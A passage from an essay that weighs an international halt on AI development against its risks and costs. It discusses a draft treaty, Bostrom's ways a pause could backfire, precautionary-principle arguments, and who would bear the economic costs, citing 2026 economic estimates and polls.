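A longer pause also gives secret projects more time. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a country training AI on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

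Some past arms agreements have lasted much longer than others. Alexander notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026. Scher and colleagues model much of their draft on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving. Nuclear arms control can survive a few such failures, but a misaligned superintelligence built by a single country could kill everyone.

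The chance of collapse affects how much risk a halt would remove. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% at full speed. An orderly end to the halt would lower it to 2%, but a collapse would set off a more reckless race and raise it to 12%. If $q$ is the chance of collapse, the halt lowers the risk when

$$(1-q) \times 2\% + q \times 12\% < 10\%$$

which means that $q$ must be below 80%. If collapse is as likely as not, the halt removes three percentage points of risk. On these illustrative numbers, a halt can be worthwhile even if it will quite possibly fail, but its supporters can't claim credit for removing the whole 10%.

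### How a halt could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of AI. Four matter especially for an international halt, and the draft treaty at least partly addresses each.

If cautious countries stop, AI development may move to less careful developers who work in secret or in countries that refuse to cooperate. The draft would make it hard for countries to stay out by letting only members buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Very few companies produce either, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The restriction should work well against large projects, which need many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, but less well against a small group that found a way to train powerful AI with few chips.

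A treaty could also leave loopholes for militaries. Bostrom warns that a pause with a national security exemption would push AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight. He thinks an international ban might avoid this if it covered everyone. The draft has no such exemption, but it allows inspectors less access to sensitive sites.

**Unused computing power could build up.** If chips and algorithms kept improving during a halt, developers could make a sudden leap when it ended. Ten years of algorithmic progress at the past rate would make each unit of computing power about 59,000 times as effective. The draft deals with this by banning the research and letting the United States and China limit how many AI chips factories make each year. If the ban held that progress to 20% a year, the ten-year increase would be about sixfold.

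Existing chips would remain under the treaty, and a country that broke it could quickly switch them from serving customers to training. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Although they propose the treaty, they decided that the extra safety wasn't clearly worth losing the AI services people already use.

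**Governments could become more authoritarian.** To enforce a halt, they would need to track chips and monitor data centres and researchers. Bostrom fears that these controls could eventually lead to some sort of global totalitarian system. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse them, but they think racing is more dangerous. They say that if a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history.

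Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon. If it is many years away, or if governments had another way to stop a company from seizing power, people would have accepted the surveillance for much less benefit. The number of people under surveillance matters too. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and governments already watch nuclear scientists and inspect reactors without becoming totalitarian. But if the research ban failed and ordinary computers became powerful enough to train dangerous AI, enforcement would have to extend to people's homes.

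**A temporary stop could become permanent.** Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced global ban is especially likely to have this result, because no country could carry on developing AI and show that it was safe. He says this could happen without anyone intending it. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each generation of them may prefer to wait a few more decades.

The draft lists conditions for lifting the halt and provides for a review conference every three years. That is better than nothing, but the conditions are only suggestions in the commentary, and the treaty doesn't oblige anyone to restart. Its procedures also favour restriction. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body can change the limits immediately for 30 days, but a lasting change needs the approval of both leading governments.

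It would be hard to design a treaty that neither collapses too early nor becomes permanent. If countries can easily end it, it may not last long enough for researchers to solve the alignment problem, but if they can't, it may stay in force after the danger has passed.

The treaty also does little about dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Alexander expects these to grow during a delay while the risk from AI shrinks, so waiting would eventually become the more dangerous choice. He thinks this would take decades rather than centuries.

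### Does catastrophe justify almost any price?

Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate their treaty. They point out that people take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry. But this compares only the risks, not the downsides of the precautions, and Germany's reactor closures show that a strict precaution can do more harm than good.

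A 10% risk justifies great sacrifices, but not unlimited ones. If safe superintelligence would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, someone who counts only the lives of people now alive could accept at most about 14 years of delay to remove the whole 10% risk. Someone who sees only an even chance of that benefit could accept nearly twice as long, and someone who cares about future generations could accept far longer. The acceptable delay therefore also depends on a judgement about what people would gain from AI, which the 10% figure doesn't measure.

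Some defenders of precaution would object to this arithmetic because nobody knows the probabilities. They could instead use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But it would be absurd to apply this rule to every decision. Nobody could cross a road to meet a friend, because the worst outcome of crossing is death and the worst outcome of staying at home is boredom.

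The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), argues that maximin is reasonable only under certain conditions. He takes the first three from John Rawls:

1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes they can hardly accept.
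4. The outcomes they consider are realistic, so that a merely imaginable disaster doesn't count.

A smoke alarm easily meets the second condition. The buyer gives up about $56 over ten years, and hardly anyone would risk their life to save that. But the alarm doesn't meet the first condition, because fire departments have decades of records. Buyers don't need maximin anyway, since the alarm passes the break-even rule.

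A halt comes much closer to meeting the first condition, but supporters who rely on that condition can't also say that the risk is 10%, since they are claiming that nobody knows the number. People disagree most about the second condition. A healthy 30-year-old with a good income may not care much about what superintelligence could add to their life, while someone with a fatal illness may care about little else, because without a new treatment their guaranteed minimum is an early death.

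A halt also probably doesn't guarantee any minimum. It could collapse and end in the same catastrophe, so its worst outcome is at least as bad as the worst outcome of racing. Smoke alarms can fail too. Both precautions make the worst outcome less likely, but maximin ignores how likely outcomes are, so strictly speaking it gives no reason to take either. Supporters who argue that a halt makes extinction less likely have to go back to estimating probabilities.

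### When the precaution is dangerous too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a more general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions carry risks of their own, so a principle that tells people to avoid any serious risk forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government that demands more testing before approving a new drug protects patients from side effects but leaves others to die waiting. Sunstein still accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also consider what the precaution costs and what new dangers it creates.

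In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel tries to defend the principle by requiring consistency. People may use a precautionary principle to recommend a measure only if applying the same principle to the measure wouldn't also rule it out. A smoke alarm meets this requirement because nobody can describe a realistic way for one to cause a disaster as bad as a fatal fire.

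A principle that people should stop any activity that could realistically cause a catastrophe would rule out the race to superintelligence. It might also rule out the draft treaty, which allows members to bomb data centres in countries that refuse to comply. If one of those countries had nuclear weapons, an attack could start a nuclear war. Removing military force from the treaty would lower that risk, but Scher and colleagues think the treaty needs deterrence to work.

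Supporters could narrow the principle so that it applies only to human extinction. The treaty would then satisfy it if a nuclear war would leave survivors, as many people expect. But the narrower principle would not count the danger of a war that killed billions, and few people would want such a rule. It would be better to admit that both options are dangerous and estimate how dangerous each is, even though the estimates will be rough.

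| Condition | Smoke alarm | International halt |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable probabilities | Not met, but the alarm doesn't need it | Largely met |
| Little interest in gains above the guaranteed minimum | Met | Disputed, especially for people who are ill |
| Other options have outcomes people can hardly accept | Met | Met if AI could cause extinction, though a halt could also end terribly |
| Realistic threat | Met | Disputed |
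| The principle doesn't condemn the precaution itself | Met | Depends on the risk of war and on how broad the principle is |

Steel also requires precautions to be efficient, meaning that if several pass the consistency test, people should prefer the one that costs least. Anyone who supports the draft treaty on precautionary grounds therefore has to show that a cheaper plan wouldn't be good enough. Scher and colleagues give reasons to doubt the cheaper plans, but they don't estimate how much more risk their own plan would remove.

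## Who would bear the cost of an AI slowdown

A householder who pays for a smoke alarm also gets the protection. An AI slowdown would protect everyone, but some people would pay far more for it than others. Suppose it cuts everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $10,000 a person at the regulators' rate. If technology shares fell by a fifth as a result, a retiree who owned $300,000 of them would lose $60,000, six times what the extra safety is worth to them. A tenant with no savings may lose only a few hundred dollars, so the two could disagree about the slowdown even if they agreed about every probability.

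### How much US growth depends on AI investment

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%.

Economists disagree about how much of the recent growth comes from AI. Jason Furman estimates that the AI boom contributed 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points (IBTimes UK, *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*). In *AI now a key driver of growth*, a July note for the consultancy Capital Economics, Shearing (2026) credited AI with about a third of US growth over the previous year. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo puts the contribution much higher, at 1.3 points (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage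 Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026).

Some of the disagreement may come from how they treat imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. Furman estimates that about 75% of data-centre investment goes on imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on imported equipment, US GDP rises by only $25 million.

GDP accounts add imported AI equipment as investment and subtract it as an import, so the two entries cancel out. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* reports a calculation that these imports took about 1.5 points off third-quarter US growth, which officials later revised to 4.3%. The article concludes that AI investment is holding growth back, but the 1.5 points reflect only the subtraction.

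### What would happen if investors pulled back

A fall in AI investment would hurt the US economy less than its size suggests, because so much of the money goes abroad. Shearing estimates that a pullback would take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). His colleague Stephen Brown thinks a recession is unlikely if demand for AI services stays firm, since developers would have reason to finish the data centres they have started.

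A loss of 0.3% of GDP is about $255 per American a year. If a slowdown cost only that much for one year, it would break even by cutting each person's risk of death by 1 in 39,000.

The economist Paul Krugman is much more pessimistic. He thinks a burst AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession, probably a worse one than the slump after the dot-com boom, and that unemployment would stay high for years. If the recession cost 2% of GDP in each of two years, the loss would be $3,400 a person and the break-even would rise to 0.034 percentage points.

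These forecasts differ partly because Shearing's figure is for a fall in investment, whereas Krugman describes a crash, in which people who lose money on shares also spend less. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn cites an estimate that people spend about 2.7 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. At that rate, a lasting loss of $3 trillion would cut annual spending by $81 billion, or about 0.3% of GDP. Chinn thinks an effect of roughly this size would slow growth without making it negative, though he warns that a disorderly crash could do more harm.

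Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard thinks a burst AI bubble could destroy up to $20 trillion of wealth, according to UDN's *AI泡沫一旦破滅…台韓恐受重傷！投銀示警全球20兆美元財富可能蒸發*. If Americans bore the whole loss and responded in the same way, they would spend $540 billion less, or 1.7% of GDP. But Perkins expects only a mild contraction, because imports would fall too.

### Why a pause could cost less than a crash, and a halt more

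These economists all describe a retreat by investors, not a decision to slow AI. A pause in training that left existing services running might cost less, because companies could keep selling those services and would still need data centres to provide them. That would meet Brown's main condition for avoiding a recession.

A halt could cost investors more. The economist Jared Bernstein puts the AI industry's revenue at just under $300 billion and says it would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify its investment. Investors might accept a delay of a few months, but they would have little reason to wait if governments ruled out the more capable models they expect to bring in that revenue. Bostrom lists recession among the ways a pause could backfire, and worries that people would then see the world as a fight over limited resources.

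The estimates also leave out lost productivity gains, which may be the largest cost. Shearing divides the boom into the development of models, the building of infrastructure and a later rise in productivity as companies use AI more widely, and he thinks most of that rise is still to come. Forecasts of a market retreat mostly cover lost construction and share wealth, so a small fall in GDP next year could accompany a much larger loss over twenty years.

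Investors may pull back from AI whatever governments do. Capital Economics already expects AI investment to fall in 2028. Losses that would have happened anyway aren't a cost of a slowdown, so a pause that began after a crash could add little to the damage.

### Investors and workers

Shareholders can lose money before any limit takes effect. After Democrats did well in the November 2026 midterm elections, investors feared that the party would restrict data-centre construction. The Nasdaq share index fell 5.5% in a day, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026). *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the broader S&P 500 fell 4.4%.

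The $2.5 trillion comes to about $7,350 per American. If the whole sum were a cost of the expected limits, they would have to cut everyone's risk of death by about 0.07 percentage points to break even. But the sum is a poor measure of that cost, because foreigners own some of the shares and investors had other worries. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) mentions the industry's debts and upheaval at the chipmaker Nvidia. Share prices also reflect only the profits investors expect, so they leave out what customers would have gained from better AI.

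Many of the losers would be ordinary savers, since Americans hold much of their retirement money in shares. Wage earners without shares have gained less from the boom. The economist Dean Baker calculates in The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* that total wages rose by only 0.6% after inflation over the past year. He thinks richer households have been spending their gains from shares.

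Some people might benefit financially from a slowdown. Baker says AI is drawing construction workers and computer chips away from other uses, and Rainey reports that investment in housing fell at an annual rate of 3.3% as data centres displaced home building. Many economists also blame AI for most of a one-percentage-point rise in the interest rate on ten-year government debt, although Baker isn't sure they are right. If a slowdown lowered mortgage rates by half a percentage point, someone taking out a $300,000 mortgage would save about $1,500 in the first year.

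The direct losses to workers look small. Technology companies haven't hired many people during the boom, and Perkins expects few job losses from stopping data-centre construction. Furman fears that companies would lay people off in a recession and then use AI instead of rehiring them. A pause in training wouldn't prevent this, because companies could use the AI systems they already had.

A slowdown could still give workers time to adjust to systems that don't exist yet. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, imagines a train of self-driving trucks running day and night on the highway between Minnesota and Texas. If a slowdown delayed those trucks by nine years, he could reach a normal retirement age in his present job. A 25-year-old driver would still have to learn another trade,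 but would have nine more years to do it.

### Taiwan, South Korea and other countries

If Americans stopped building data centres, much of the lost income would be in Taiwan and South Korea. According to Bank of America figures in Globes' *ה-AI מזניק את אסיה, אך המרוויחות הגדולות עלולות לשלם את המחיר*, exports of chips and computing equipment equal about 67% of GDP in Taiwan, 20% in South Korea and 5% in China. If those exports fell by a tenth, the lost sales would equal 6.7% of Taiwan's GDP but only 0.5% of China's. (Taiwan's loss of income would be smaller than that, because its factories import many of their parts and materials.)

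These countries have also gained the most so far. The International Monetary Fund found that South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand beat its growth forecasts for the first quarter of 2026 by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026).

In the South Korean central bank's pessimistic scenario for a slowdown in US spending, the country's chip exports would be $50 billion to $100 billion lower than the bank had forecast, and economic growth in 2027 would be about 0.4 percentage points lower, according to The Straits Times' *Bank of Korea warns country’s chip exports could fall*. The lost growth is equivalent to roughly $150 per South Korean.

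South Korean shareholders have already lost far more. By late November the country's main share index had fallen 48% from its June peak, according to The Business Times' *Asia has less to fear from the AI correction*. The central bank's scenario is also milder than a halt, since it assumes that chip prices fall by only 10%. Under the draft treaty described earlier, the United States and China could limit chip production, so Taiwan and South Korea, which would have no veto, could lose a large part of their income.

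Europeans have much less to lose in the short run. Shearing estimates that AI added only 0.1% to 0.2% to GDP in Britain and the euro zone over the year to July. A Londoner would get the same reduction in extinction risk as a chip worker in Taiwan, at a fraction of the immediate cost.

Limits in one country could help others. Citigroup thinks tighter rules in the United States might shift demand for data centres to Malaysia. But Malaysia would gain because AI development had moved abroad, so the limits would reduce the risk by less.

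### Old, sick and poor people

Old and sick people may not live long enough to benefit from superintelligence if it arrives late. Bostrom argues that they should prefer an earlier launch than young, healthy people do, if each considers only their own interests. So should people whose lives are going badly, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

The waiting rule from his timing model shows how large the conflict between age groups could be. The table assumes a 20% risk of extinction and 1,400 years of life for anyone who survives a successful launch. The death rates are rough US figures.

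| Person | Chance of dying within a year | Fall in extinction risk needed to justify a year's wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30-year-old | 0.15% | 0.05 points |
| 50-year-old | 0.4% | 0.25 points |
| 80-year-old | 5% | 4 points |
| Patient with an illness that kills half of people within a year | 50% | More than the whole 20 points |

To be worthwhile for the 80-year-old, the delay must add about 80 times as much safety as it must for the 30-year-old. No safety research could make the wait worthwhile for the patient, who has an 80% chance of survival with a launch now and at most 50% with a delay. But the table is based on cures arriving as soon as superintelligence does. If they took ten years, the patient would probably die either way, and so would many 80-year-olds.

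Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to people who are worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism, strengthens the case for an early launch. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because they die younger. This is true even though their populations are younger, which might otherwise be a reason to favour delay.

It is harder to say whether old or young people are worse off. Bostrom considers several measures:

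- **Years left to live.** Old people have fewer, so giving them extra weight favours an earlier launch.
- **Years already lived.** Young people have had fewer, which favours a later launch. Bostrom rejects this measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He doesn't think the younger child has a stronger claim to it.
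- **Total length of life.** In rich countries, medical progress should let most young people live longer than today's old people, so old people again get more weight. In poor countries, where many children die in infancy, the result is less clear.

The opposite conclusion follows from what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. On this view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer adds little. An 80-year-old then has little to gain from superintelligence and little to lose if it kills everyone. A 20-year-old could lose the 50 years they have left until 70. The gains from success shrink and young people's interests count for more, so the best launch date is significantly later.

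Bostrom rejects the full cup view because he thinks people who hold it confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that old age often brings. If people could be healthy at 90, with their friends still alive, he sees no reason why another year should be worth less to them. He also cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would trade for excellent health. Over two-thirds would trade a month at most.

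That study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that old people's interests deserve extra weight. Someone can reject the full cup view and still think it matters that a 20-year-old killed by AI would lose about 60 years of ordinary life, while an 80-year-old would lose about nine.

Poor people's interest in an early launch depends on whether they would share in the benefits, a question Bostrom mostly sets aside. Effective HIV drugs reached rich countries in 1996, but a decade later most Africans who needed them still went without. If treatments developed by superintelligence spread as slowly, poor people would face the same risk of extinction as everyone else but wait much longer to be treated.

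### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans seem to want slower AI development. In a poll of adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, taken on September 24–28, 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said about the right speed and 8% said too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The question didn't include the cost of a slowdown, so a person who answered "too fast" may be willing to give up $10,000 for one, or nothing. The answers also don't show what people are afraid of. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting workers.

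A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults, taken on September 16–18, comes closer to asking about the trade-off. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI down but very few want to stop it completely. Most think AI can lead to medical breakthroughs, so they have at least some idea of what a slowdown might delay. But most also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. The country can slow down and stay ahead only if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough that losing some of it wouldn't let China catch up.

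The polls give little support to the idea that old people are in a hurry for AI. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70% of people under 30 in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 or over. The difference fits Bostrom's argument, but a clear majority of older people still said "too fast". CBS News found that views didn't closely follow age.

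This doesn't refute Bostrom, because he is describing people's interests, not their opinions. He points out that people may disagree about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterwards, and that old people may care about their grandchildren. A more useful poll would offer a specific trade, such as waiting two years for new medical treatments in return for cutting the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%.

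Votes aren't a much better guide to what people would pay to slow AI. Someone who votes to keep a data centre out of their county may be thinking about noise or electricity bills, and most of the cost of blocking it falls on other people, including shareholders and Taiwanese chipmakers.

### Whether anyone could compensate the losers

If a slowdown passes the break-even test, the people who gain from it gain enough in total to compensate those who lose. But its main benefit is a lower risk of death, which a government can't tax. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points may be worth $10,000 to someone, but it doesn't give them any money, so compensation would have to come out of people's actual incomes.

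Jones's proposed tax on AI chips could raise some of the money, although he suggests using it to fund safety research. Bernstein says the industry plans to invest about $6 trillion through 2030. If half of that were spent on chips and companies didn't change their plans, a 5% tax would raise about $150 billion. In practice, a tax would reduce sales, so chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would bear part of it.

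The tax would also raise the least money when people most needed compensation, because developers would buy fewer chips during a slowdown. A government could avoid a shortfall by starting the tax early and saving the revenue, much as home insurers collect premiums before any damage occurs.

Workers couldn't rely on the government to arrange help after a pause had begun. Krugman predicts that if a crash comes within two years, the White House and Congress won't agree on a response. Furman thinks President Trump might want to send out stimulus cheques, as he did during the pandemic. A law that raised unemployment benefits automatically once a pause began would give workers more certainty.

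Investors have a weaker claim to compensation, since they chose to take a risk for profit. If governments promised to cover their losses from any safety rule, companies would also find it easier to raise money for dangerous projects. South Korea is considering a fund of 10.7 trillion won (about $8 billion) to support share prices. That could help shareholders but not a factory worker who has lost a job.

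Compensating Taiwan and South Korea could make a slowdown more effective as well as fairer. An international halt would depend on controlling the supply of chips, and countries that expected to lose much of their income would have good reason to resist it. The United States could offer them a share of the revenue from a chip tax, although American voters might object to sending the money abroad.

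Patients would be the hardest to compensate, because money can't help someone who has died waiting for a cure. A government could spend more on drug trials and on medical research with existing AI, which even the draft treaty would allow. That might save many lives during a slowdown, but often not the lives of the people who would have been cured if AI had not been slowed.
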